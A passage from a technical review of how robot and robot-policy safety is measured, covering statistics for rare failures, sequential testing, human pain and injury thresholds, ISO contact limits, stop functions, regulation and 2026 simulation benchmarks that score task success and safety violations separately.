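Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires nearly 100 deaths.

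Both calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout. Developers may retrain a robot's policy many times in a year, and hours from an older version count only if the new one fails no more often. A change that improves average performance could still introduce a rare new failure.

### From one step to a whole shift

Small failure rates compound quickly when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a robot completes 50 steps in a row about 60% of the time (0.99^50). Completing all 50 steps 99% of the time requires each step to succeed 99.98% of the time. Holiday Robotics makes the same point about factory work in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). A robot that succeeds at 95% of jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% does so 82% of the time.

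Compounding also makes a clean record on a single step less reassuring. After 300 trials of one step without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean a 60% success rate over 50 such steps. After only 20 trials without a failure, the rate could still be so high that the robot would finish all 50 steps less than once in a thousand attempts.

The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task. A robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again can do much better. If each try has an independent 90% chance of success, allowing one retry raises the step's success rate to 99%. Retrying doesn't help if the first attempt broke the object.

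For robots that work continuously, engineers often report *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. Three failures in 600 hours give an MTBF of 200 hours. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/MTBF). This robot would complete an eight-hour shift without a failure 96% of the time, but 200 hours only 37% of the time. Because the estimate is based on only three failures, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 68 to 970 hours.

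Like a success rate, an MTBF doesn't reflect severity unless the researchers count each kind of failure separately. Long demonstrations are also weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem. Gao and colleagues mention a robot that made espresso for 13 hours. Even if it never failed, a run of that length would only rule out, at 95% confidence, an MTBF shorter than about 4.3 hours.

Success over repeated attempts can be measured in two very different ways. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding in all k is p^k.

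| Success rate per try | At least once in 3 tries | All 3 tries | All 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 99.9999% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots and can retry after a failure, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of cases on its first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. The second figure is useful if failures only waste time, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed three times in a row on the same case without retries. That rate would be 12.5% if every run had an independent 50% chance of success, but 50% if the model always succeeded on half the cases and never on the rest. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated runs of each case, including cases where the model has already succeeded.

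When failure is hazardous, success in all k tries is the more relevant measure, because a later success doesn't undo an injury. But ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so on a benchmark with 100 tasks at that success rate, it would get about 11 perfect scores by luck.

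### Stopping a test early

Because trials are expensive, researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals and tests don't allow this, because they assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance. For example, a team using the CORE-RL figures might plan 45 trials, extend the test to 77 after seeing a failure, and then extend it to 105 and 132 if necessary. A robot with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass at one of these four points about 20% of the time, twice the error rate the team thinks it has.

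*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which tests whether to keep each update to a self-improving policy, used real data to measure the effect of repeated testing. If researchers had repeated an ordinary test after every 10 logs, they would have accepted 5.9% of the updates that brought no gain, against an intended 2.5%. If they had tested only once, after 50 logs, they would have accepted 0.8%.

A *sequential test* lets researchers check results repeatedly by making each check stricter. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP, which compares two policies on success or failure. Its users choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false result, say 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the planned trials. After each pair of trials, it looks up the two success counts in a precomputed table to determine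 whether to stop and name a winner or continue. If the trials reach the maximum without a decision, the comparison is inconclusive.

In one experiment, one version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have distinguished them after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Two closer comparisons, 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%, remained undecided after 100 trials per policy. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The reduction relative to a fixed number of trials is a separate figure, and depends mainly on the difference between the policies' success rates.

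Very rare events still take many trials to measure. In simulation, STEP took 225 rollouts per policy to separate success rates of 0% and 3% on a block-stacking task, with a 1% risk of error. The mathematics is the same whether the rare event is a success or a failure, so it should take about as many rollouts to distinguish a robot that breaks a rule in 3% of attempts from one that never does.

Comparing many policies at once also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so if all were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% risk of error would produce about one false difference on average. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the pairs, but then every comparison needs more trials. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) instead reassign each settled pair's share of the risk to the pairs still undecided, and run more trials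 of the policies that are hard to separate. Their method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods. Simulation results can guide how the method first divides the risk. If the simulation is misleading, the method needs more trials, but the chance of a false ranking stays within the chosen limit.

### Learning more from each trial

A pass/fail score discards information. If one robot completes five of six steps and another never moves, both fail, and the two trials don't show which is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces N-SCORE, a sequential test that works with any score between 0 and 1.

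The test starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies that value by 1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using earlier results. When the evidence reaches 20, the researchers can stop and declare the new policy better. If the new policy isn't better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). If ξ is fixed at 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.4 higher in every pair, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, so the test ends after 17 pairs.

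The test was applied to existing records from a large study of robot policies. Comparing two policies on each of five hardware tasks, with a fixed 50 trials per policy, would take 500 trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, needed 376. With partial credit for completed steps, N-SCORE needed 286 and a related test needed 260, about 45% fewer than the fixed plan. In simulation the reduction was about 70%. The reduction on a single task could be larger. On a fruit-separating task, partial credit distinguished the policies after 18 trials per policy, compared with 77 using pass/fail scores.

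With partial credit, a policy can score higher on average and still finish the task less often. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports both success rates and average scores for its simulated tasks. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 29.7% of rollouts on simple tasks and 13.5% on complex ones, but its average score was higher on the complex tasks (0.44) than on the simple ones (0.39). Anyone comparing only the scores would conclude that π0.5 handles complex tasks better.

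N-SCORE works with any bounded score, not only progress, so researchers could also use it to compare the severity of two policies' violations, for example on a scale from 0 to 1 like the Violation Severity Index. Near misses would also provide evidence if the scale gave them a value. This could be especially useful for safety, where outright violations may be too rare to show a difference between two policies.

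### Bounds on the whole distribution

An average can also hide a few very bad runs. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates a worst-case bound on the whole distribution of scores. The method starts from the *cumulative distribution function*, which gives the share of attempts at or below each score. With few attempts, the observed share could be too low or too high by luck, so the method adds an allowance that covers every score at once.

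The classic version of this bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, makes the allowance √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where α is the accepted risk of error and n is the number of trials. With 50 trials and a 5% risk, the allowance is 17 percentage points. If a robot came within 5 centimetres of a person's hand in 2 of 50 trials, or 4%, the upper bound on how often it would do so in future trials under the same conditions is therefore 21%. Researchers can choose the 5-centimetre threshold after seeing the data, because the bound holds for every threshold at once. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter version that needs fewer trials.

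Even so, the method is better at ruling out common problems than rare ones. Cutting the classic allowance to 5 percentage points takes about 600 trials, and cutting it to 1 point takes about 15,000. The zero-failure bound is more useful for the extreme end of the distribution. If a robot's closest approach in 20 trials was 10 centimetres, it could come closer than that in up to 14% of future trials. Estimating how much closer would require further assumptions.

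### Trials that are not independent

All of these methods assume that trials are independent and come from the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues note that experimenters commonly break this assumption by running trials until enough have gone well, or by testing while conditions change, for instance as the laboratory darkens at sunset.

Trials that share a setup tend to have similar results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on five starting arrangements, five times each. Both policies always succeeded on three of the arrangements and mostly failed on a fourth. The 25 trials per policy therefore provide much less information about performance on new arrangements than trials on 25 different arrangements would. If one policy had been tested mostly on easy arrangements and the other mostly on hard ones, the comparison would not have shown which was better.

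*LEAF* has three versions of each of its 40 tasks. Treating all 120 cases as independent gives a Wilson interval of 41–59% for GPT-6 Astra's success rate on first attempts. If the three versions of a task always had the same outcome, there would be only 40 independent results, and the interval would widen to 35–65%. The correct width is probably between these two. When the researchers compared models, they kept the three versions of each task together as one unit and found no significant difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded in 47.5% of first attempts.

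Consecutive attempts can be even more closely linked. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, robots work for hours without anyone resetting the scene, so a part dropped during one job may block the next ten. Holiday Robotics therefore treats the run, not the job, as the unit for statistics, so 1,000 jobs completed in one run count as a single observation. The longer test is still worth doing because it can reveal failures that a reset would hide.

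To prevent some of these problems, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which is running, and using image overlays to place objects in the same positions for each. Researchers can then pair the trials that start from the same arrangement. Pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail don't help show which is better. If one policy wins all six of the remaining pairs, equally reliable policies would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time.

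They also recommend that someone other than the evaluator write detailed success criteria beforehand. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and one a success.

### Faults that more trials cannot fix

A confidence interval accounts for random variation between trials but not for errors in the test itself. If the test has such errors, more trials only narrow the interval around a wrong success rate. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%, with a Wilson interval of 1.1–5.7%, which excludes the true success rate of zero. The researchers removed the five scenes and checked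 every remaining success on video.

A fair estimate of a robot's success rate can also become useless when the conditions of use no longer match those of the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated part of their shirt-folding test after someone had reorganised the laboratory. A policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on the same starting arrangements now failed all eight. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in eight trials would be about 1 in 4,400.

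Testing a robot in more places often helps more than repeating the test in one. Suppose a robot completes 300 trials without failing, 15 in each of 20 randomly chosen kitchens. Its failure rate on new attempts in those same kitchens could still be as high as about 1%. But some other kitchens could have a feature that makes the robot fail every time, such as a glass door that its camera can't see. Because the robot was tested in only 20 kitchens, up to 14% of all kitchens could have such a feature.

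Even that bound holds only if the kitchens are chosen at random, and laboratories rarely choose test sites that way. They also leave out conditions that are dangerous or awkward to stage, such as a toddler running under the arm. Three hundred trials without a failure in an empty kitchen give no upper bound on how often the robot would hit a person standing there.

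## Injury experiments and the safety standards built on them

How badly a robot would hurt a person depends on its speed, its mass, the shape of the part that touches them and where on the body it hits. Researchers study mild harm by pressing or striking volunteers until it starts to hurt. For severe injuries, they use crash-test dummies, dead bodies and animal tissue. The limits based on these experiments are the closest robotics has to an agreed safety margin for contact with people, although they were written for factory arms.

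### Where pain begins

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that many of today's limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) added impact tests to slow pinching tests, with 112 volunteers of working age and 28 places on the body. For slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin at 1 millimetre a second. The volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain, and the probe sprang back. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep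 masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

The team used a foam disc 30 millimetres across for blunt contact, and an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges for "semi-sharp" contact. Under slow pressure from the disc, pain began at an average of 32 newtons on the jaw muscle, 43 on the abdomen and 129 on the kneecap. No volunteer suffered even a slight injury. The team left out the neck muscle because its doctors feared that impacts could affect the nerves beside it.

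Behrens and colleagues propose limits at the 75th percentile, the force at which three quarters of a workforce that is 70% male would feel slight pain. The existing pressure limits for pinching use the same percentile. Contact at these limits should still not injure people, because early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain.

Pain thresholds are hard to reproduce, though. Behrens and colleagues also tested 11 people with the same kind of block that the Mainz team had used, and the Mainz pressures were on average almost three times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz team found a threshold of 335 newtons per square centimetre, while Behrens and colleagues found 49. The Mainz team had also reported that abdominal pain began at a force of only 36 newtons, which is very hard to reconcile with their pressure figure. Park,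 Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body, and their results were much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

The choice of volunteers also limits these studies. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured the most pain people could bear as well as the onset of pain, but only in 40 healthy men. None of these studies tested young children or frail elderly people.

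### Dummies and tissue

Tests on volunteers can't show where serious injury begins, so researchers use crash dummies and animal tissue. At the German Aerospace Center in 2007, Sami Haddadin, Alin Albu-Schäffer and Gerd Hirzinger drove a lightweight arm into the head of a car-industry crash dummy at up to 2 metres per second. The standard head-injury score stayed far below the level for serious injury. But their group's later tests with knives and other tools on pig tissue showed that a light arm could stab deeply at speeds where a blunt blow would do little harm, unless it detected the contact and stopped very quickly.

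Zanella and colleagues review older experiments that measured how much energy it takes to break a skull or tear the ligaments and discs of the neck. Energy is a useful measure because a robot's controller can calculate and limit it. But the experiments used dead tissue, and the injuries they measured are far more severe than a bruise. Data on mild injuries in living people are largely missing, so pain serves as a cautious substitute.

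### The force table and the factor of two

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned this evidence into a table of force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence. The pressure limits for pinching came from the Mainz study. According to Behrens and colleagues, the force limits for blunt contact came from a search of earlier literature, and ISO treats them as preliminary. In 2025, ISO copied the limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots.

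The table distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot presses or traps a body part, from *transient* contact, a brief blow from which the person can recoil. People tolerate more force when it is brief, so the limit for contacts shorter than half a second is twice the quasi-static limit. This doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face.

Behrens and colleagues' measurements support the factor of two as an average, but not for every body part. Their limits for blunt impacts averaged 1.8 times those for blunt pinching. The ratio was about 2.6 for a fingertip but only 1.2 for the shoulder muscle. For semi-sharp contact, the average ratio was 2.8.

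The next table compares the ISO force limits listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) with the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact. All values are in newtons.

| Place on the body | ISO, clamping | ISO, impact | Behrens, pinching | Behrens, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 130 | 110 | 150 |
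| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 60 | 90 |
| Lower back | 210 | 420 | 110 | 180 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 280 | 150 | 250 |
| Shin | 130 | 260 | 150 | 260 |

The two sets of limits roughly agree for the hand and shin. For the abdomen and back, the ISO limits are about twice the measured force or more. The probe may explain part of the gap, since the force at which pain begins depends on the size and softness of whatever touches the skin. Even so, a robot that just meets the ISO limit for the abdomen would probably cause more than slight pain.

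### The permitted speed

A robot can't know the force of a collision in advance, but it can control its speed. ISO therefore converts force limits into speeds with a simple model. A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass m_H, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By then, the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). The spring has stored that energy, which equals F²/2k when the force is F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

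v_max = F_max / √(μ × k)

ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.545 kilograms for a Franka Panda, a common research arm, carrying no load. The table gives the abdomen an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre. With these values and the impact limit of 220 newtons, the permitted speed is 1.0 metre per second.

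The next table gives the margins if the arm actually moves at 0.7 metres per second.

| Contact at 0.7 m/s | Permitted speed | Force limit | Predicted force | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, free to recoil | 1.00 m/s | 220 N | 154 N | 66 N |
| Abdomen, trapped against a counter | 0.47 m/s | 110 N | 165 N | −55 N |
| Face, free to recoil | 0.15 m/s | 65 N | 300 N | −235 N |

The calculation treats m_H as infinite for the trapped abdomen because the person can't move away. Zanella and colleagues recommend this, although ISO's formula doesn't include it. The robot makes the same movement in all three rows, so a benchmark that records only its speed can't show whether the robot stayed within the limit.

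The margin depends just as much on which limit applies. The first contact would exceed Behrens and colleagues' proposed abdominal limit of 90 newtons by 64 newtons. If bruising starts at three times that limit, or 270 newtons, the contact would still be about 116 newtons below the bruising threshold.

A robot that can't detect which part of the body it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe if it hits the face. This limits the Panda to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if it could also trap the person. Zanella and colleagues calculate that an arm that could recognise a free-moving torso and work out its own effective mass in each position could move more than ten times as fast. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to rely on cameras and learned perception, which are much harder to certify than a fixed speed limit.

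### Measuring a real contact

Because the formula is only a model, engineers also measure the force directly. They fix a *pressure-force measurement device* where a person might be and drive the robot into it. A spring and a soft pad represent a particular body part, and a sensor records the force from first contact. A thin film can show how the pressure is spread. Software compares the initial peak force with the impact limit, and the force remaining after half a second with the clamping limit.

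ISO/PAS 5672, published in November 2023 (ISO, 2023), specifies how to take and analyse these measurements. It applies to professional use in industry and services. It does not cover consumer robots, but testers may use its methods for them.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, used such a device to check the formula on four commercial arms. They simulated a hand trapped against a surface and chose speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second, at which the formula predicted 280 newtons. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. At the same speed, one arm produced 427 newtons close to its base and 292 further out. For a person's back, by contrast, the formula mostly predicted far more force than they measured.

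Kirschner and colleagues also found that ISO's wording can be read two ways for a robot that hits a trapped hand and immediately backs off. The brief contact suggests using the impact formula, but the hand can't recoil. Treating the hand as free would permit about 1.25 metres per second. They expected the force at that speed to exceed 500 newtons, the most their device could take, so they didn't run the test.

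Given these results, physical measurement is much better evidence than calculation, at least for hands, but it is slow. Finding a safe speed for one position and one body part took about 52 minutes, so testing three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. Engineers can test the worst movements of a factory arm because it repeats only a few, but a learned policy may approach the same cup along a different path every time, so nobody can list all its possible contacts in advance.

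### Keeping a distance

Instead of making contact gentle, a robot can stop before it happens. This approach, *speed and separation monitoring*, requires the robot to stay far enough away that it can come to rest before a person reaches it. The required distance is the sum of:

- the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes
- the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake
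- the robot's stopping distance
- an allowance for body parts that the sensor may miss, such as an outstretched arm
- allowances for errors in measuring both positions.

Machinery standards use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and ISO 13855 allows 0.85 metres for an arm that the sensor can't detect. The other values here are invented. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in another 0.3 seconds. The position errors add up to 6 centimetres.

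| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Stopping distance | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Reach of an arm | | 0.85 m |
| Position errors | | 0.06 m |
| Required separation | | 1.80 m |

If the person is 2.2 metres away, the margin is 40 centimetres. If the robot begins to stop when the person is exactly 1.80 metres away, it comes to rest 0.91 metres from the person's body, and an outstretched hand could be within 6 centimetres of the robot.

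Someone running at 2.5 metres per second would cover an extra 36 centimetres during the stop and could touch the robot while it was still moving. Each extra tenth of a second of software reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, so a vision model that takes half a second to detect a person would add more than a metre.

### Certifying the stop function

Both methods fail if the speed limiter or the brake doesn't work when needed. *Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that studies how reliably such protective functions work. The standard ISO 13849-1 assigns each function a *performance level* based on how often it fails dangerously.

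| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required an industrial robot's safety functions to meet performance level d, which limits their rate of dangerous failures, unless a risk assessment justified another level. Testing a finished robot long enough to prove it meets that limit would take centuries, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts.

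Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the robot, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The circuit checks itself every hour and stops the robot if it finds a fault. The chance that both channels fail independently within the same hour is about 1 in 10 billion. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through overheating, these shared failures happen about once in 5 million hours. They account for nearly all the remaining risk and put the circuit in level d.

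This method doesn't work for a learned policy. Tables of parts don't give the rate at which a policy mistakes a hand for a cup, because that error doesn't come from wear. Redundancy doesn't help either, because two copies of the same network would make the same mistake. For ordinary software, standards rely on a precise specification and checks that the code meets it, but nobody can write a complete specification for "tidy the kitchen". A stop function has a much simpler task, such as cutting power to the motors within a set time after a signal, and engineers can test it against every fault they can list.

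The stop function is harder to define for a robot that balances. Cutting the power makes a factory arm safe, but a two-legged robot would fall over. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes this as one of the main difficulties with humanoids. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes near. It has less far to fall from there, but it still needs working motors and balance control to kneel.

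### Whether the policy needs its own safety tests

Some engineers argue that a certified protective layer makes safety tests of the policy unnecessary. If an independent controller limits speed and force whatever the policy commands, the policy's mistakes can't make the robot exceed those limits. Factories already work this way, and nobody certifies the program that tells an arm where to weld. The developer can also retrain the policy every week without redoing the safety case. Generative Bionics, an Italian company that plans to test its humanoid in a shipyard in early 2027, similarly combines AI with separate safety controls.

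The opposing argument is that the layer protects only against hazards it can sense. A speed limiter would not have stopped the simulated robot that brought a toddler a knife, because the robot could have delivered it slowly and gently. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, adds that existing safety frameworks assume predictable machines in controlled surroundings. In Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. iMerit has a commercial interest in robots learning from more data, but Cass's argument doesn't depend on that interest.

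The first position is convincing for harm that a controller can prevent without understanding the task, such as a hard blow from the arm. It is much weaker for harm that depends on what the robot is holding, who is nearby or what the instruction means. ISO's rules only partly support it. Since 2025, ISO 10218-2 has treated only a whole application as collaborative, never a robot on its own, so the gripper, the load and the task all count. When a learned policy chooses the task's movements, it is hard to justify leaving the policy's behavior out of the risk assessment.

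Even with a perfect protective layer, the policy would still be worth testing. A policy that triggers the stop 50 times a day gets little done, and each stop depends on the protection working. Benchmarks could easily report how often the layer intervenes as a safety measure.

### Rules for robots outside the factory

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the main industrial robot standard, doesn't apply to homes. It excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public.

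Walking robots don't yet have a finished safety standard. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it doesn't cover robots under continuous remote control. A planned second part will cover how to install these robots safely.

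Jin (2026) reports in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* that there is an international test standard for walking robots. It measures how well legged service robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well on these performance tests and still break someone's foot if it fell.

China has six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also require a robot to grasp rigid objects successfully in at least 90% of attempts, and soft or fragile ones in at least 85%.

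A speed limit that ignores mass protects people less from heavier robots. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid walks into someone's abdomen at 0.5 metres per second with its whole weight behind it. ISO's formula predicts a force of about 245 newtons, which exceeds the impact limit of 220. A robot half as heavy would stay under the limit at the same speed, at about 207 newtons. The grasping requirement is a success rate and doesn't account for the severity of failures.

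For homes and public places, ISO 25785-1 refers readers to ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of that standard covers personal-care robots, including mobile servant robots, robots that carry people and wearable devices that help people move. ISO has since worked on a revision that extends the standard to service robots in general. The standard requires manufacturers to assess many household hazards, but it does not set a numerical limit and a test for each.

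In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. This could include a learned system that detects people and triggers a stop, but generally not a policy that only moves the arm while a conventional safety system monitors it. In either case, the manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine.

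Manufacturers often show compliance with such laws by following European standards that the Commission has formally recognised. Work on the European version of ISO 25785-1 began only in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, so it's unlikely to be ready when the regulation takes effect. ISO is also drafting a standard for the datasets that developers use to train and test humanoids. This would address the robots' learned components more directly, although good data doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

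### Hazards without an agreed test

Falls are the largest physical hazard that the contact limits don't cover. A 60-kilogram humanoid releases about 410 joules when it topples and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres. The ISO model allows the abdomen to absorb about 2.4 joules in an impact. A person underneath would absorb only part of the robot's energy, but even 5% would be more than eight times the limit. ISO/PAS 5672 explicitly excludes falling, along with friction, shearing, electrical and chemical hazards. Tests of whether a robot stays upright on a slope don't measure how badly it would injure someone it fell on.

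A force margin doesn't show whether contact with a sharp object is safe. If a robot presses the tip of a knife against someone's abdomen with 10 newtons, the force is 100 newtons below ISO's clamping limit. But if the tip has an area of 1 square millimetre, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, about 20 times the limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the abdomen. The guidance in ISO/TS 15066 is to avoid sharp contact. That is reasonable in a factory, where an engineer chooses the tools, but a kitchen robot has to handle knives.

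Children are a problem for both the limits and the assumptions behind them. No table gives a pain threshold for a four-year-old, and the infant data that Zanella and colleagues mention concern skull fractures. A child's face can be at the height of an adult's abdomen, so a Panda arm moving at 0.7 metres per second could pass the ISO check for the adult but exceed the face limit by 235 newtons if it hit the child. Children can run faster than the assumed 1.6 metres per second, and they may grab the robot or climb on it. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, of the standards body ASTM, lists untrained users among the risks that current standards overlook.

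Hot liquids can cause severe burns with almost no force, so a robot could spill boiling soup on a child without exceeding any limit in the contact table. ISO 13732-1 gives burn thresholds for touching hot surfaces, but it doesn't specify how far a robot may tilt a full saucepan beside a person. There is no agreed test for this. A useful one would have to account for the liquid's temperature and volume, the spill's path and the person's position.

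## Simulation studies that score success and safety separately

In 2026, several research groups published benchmarks that score every simulated rollout separately for reaching the goal and for following safety rules. All of them found that policies often reach the goal unsafely. The unsafe share of successes ranges from 6% to more than 70%, largely because the benchmarks use different tasks, rules and limits.

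### Adding safety rules to existing benchmarks

For their benchmark, SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues left the tasks in LIBERO and RoboCasa365 unchanged and scored the rollouts afterwards. They ran 18 policies on the usual 40 LIBERO tasks and nine on 18 single-skill RoboCasa365 tasks, such as turning on a microwave. Three policies ran on both, so the benchmark has 27 entries from 24 policies. They checked each rollout against up to eight kinds of rule, including limits on contact force, on how far the robot may push other objects and on how far it may tilt what it carries.

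On LIBERO, fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts but broke a safety rule in 18–28%. The safest, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of rollouts and broke a rule in 18%. The most common violations were exceeding the 200-newton force limit and pushing another object more than 5 millimetres. No rollout broke the rules on joint torque or slipping grasps.

The problem was worse in the RoboCasa365 kitchens, where 38–56% of each policy's successes broke a rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine for safety. Among the five policies that ran on the same set of scenes, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of rollouts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Policies with higher success rates completed more tasks both with and without violations. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the task without a violation in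 44% of its rollouts, compared with 23% for the weakest of the five.

Of the nine policies, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst Violation Severity Index, at 0.318 compared with 0.195 for π0.5. It succeeded unsafely in only 12.3% of rollouts, partly because it succeeded in only 32.4% overall. π0 broke the rules somewhat more often than π0.5, and its violations were also more severe. Dividing each policy's index by its share of unsafe rollouts gives an average severity per unsafe rollout of 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5.

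Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on the same two benchmarks, applying their own rules, which cover contact as well as matters such as hygiene and the order of steps. Five of the policies ran on all 50 RoboCasa365 test tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. Depending on the policy, 29–42% of RoboCasa365 rollouts broke at least one rule, compared with 3–27% on LIBERO.

On RoboCasa365, the share of rollouts with a violation rose from 12% on single-skill tasks to 60% on the longest ones. Longer tasks have more occasions for something to go wrong, but the policies also handled each risky moment less reliably, as violations per triggering event rose from about 0.03 to 0.075.

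### Tasks with an unsafe shortcut

Many ordinary benchmark tasks offer few opportunities to do harm, so other groups designed tasks around a hazard. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks that a robot can complete either safely or unsafely. In one, the robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. The safe solution is to move the bottle first. A robot that moves the can straight away makes the bottle fall but still counts as successful.

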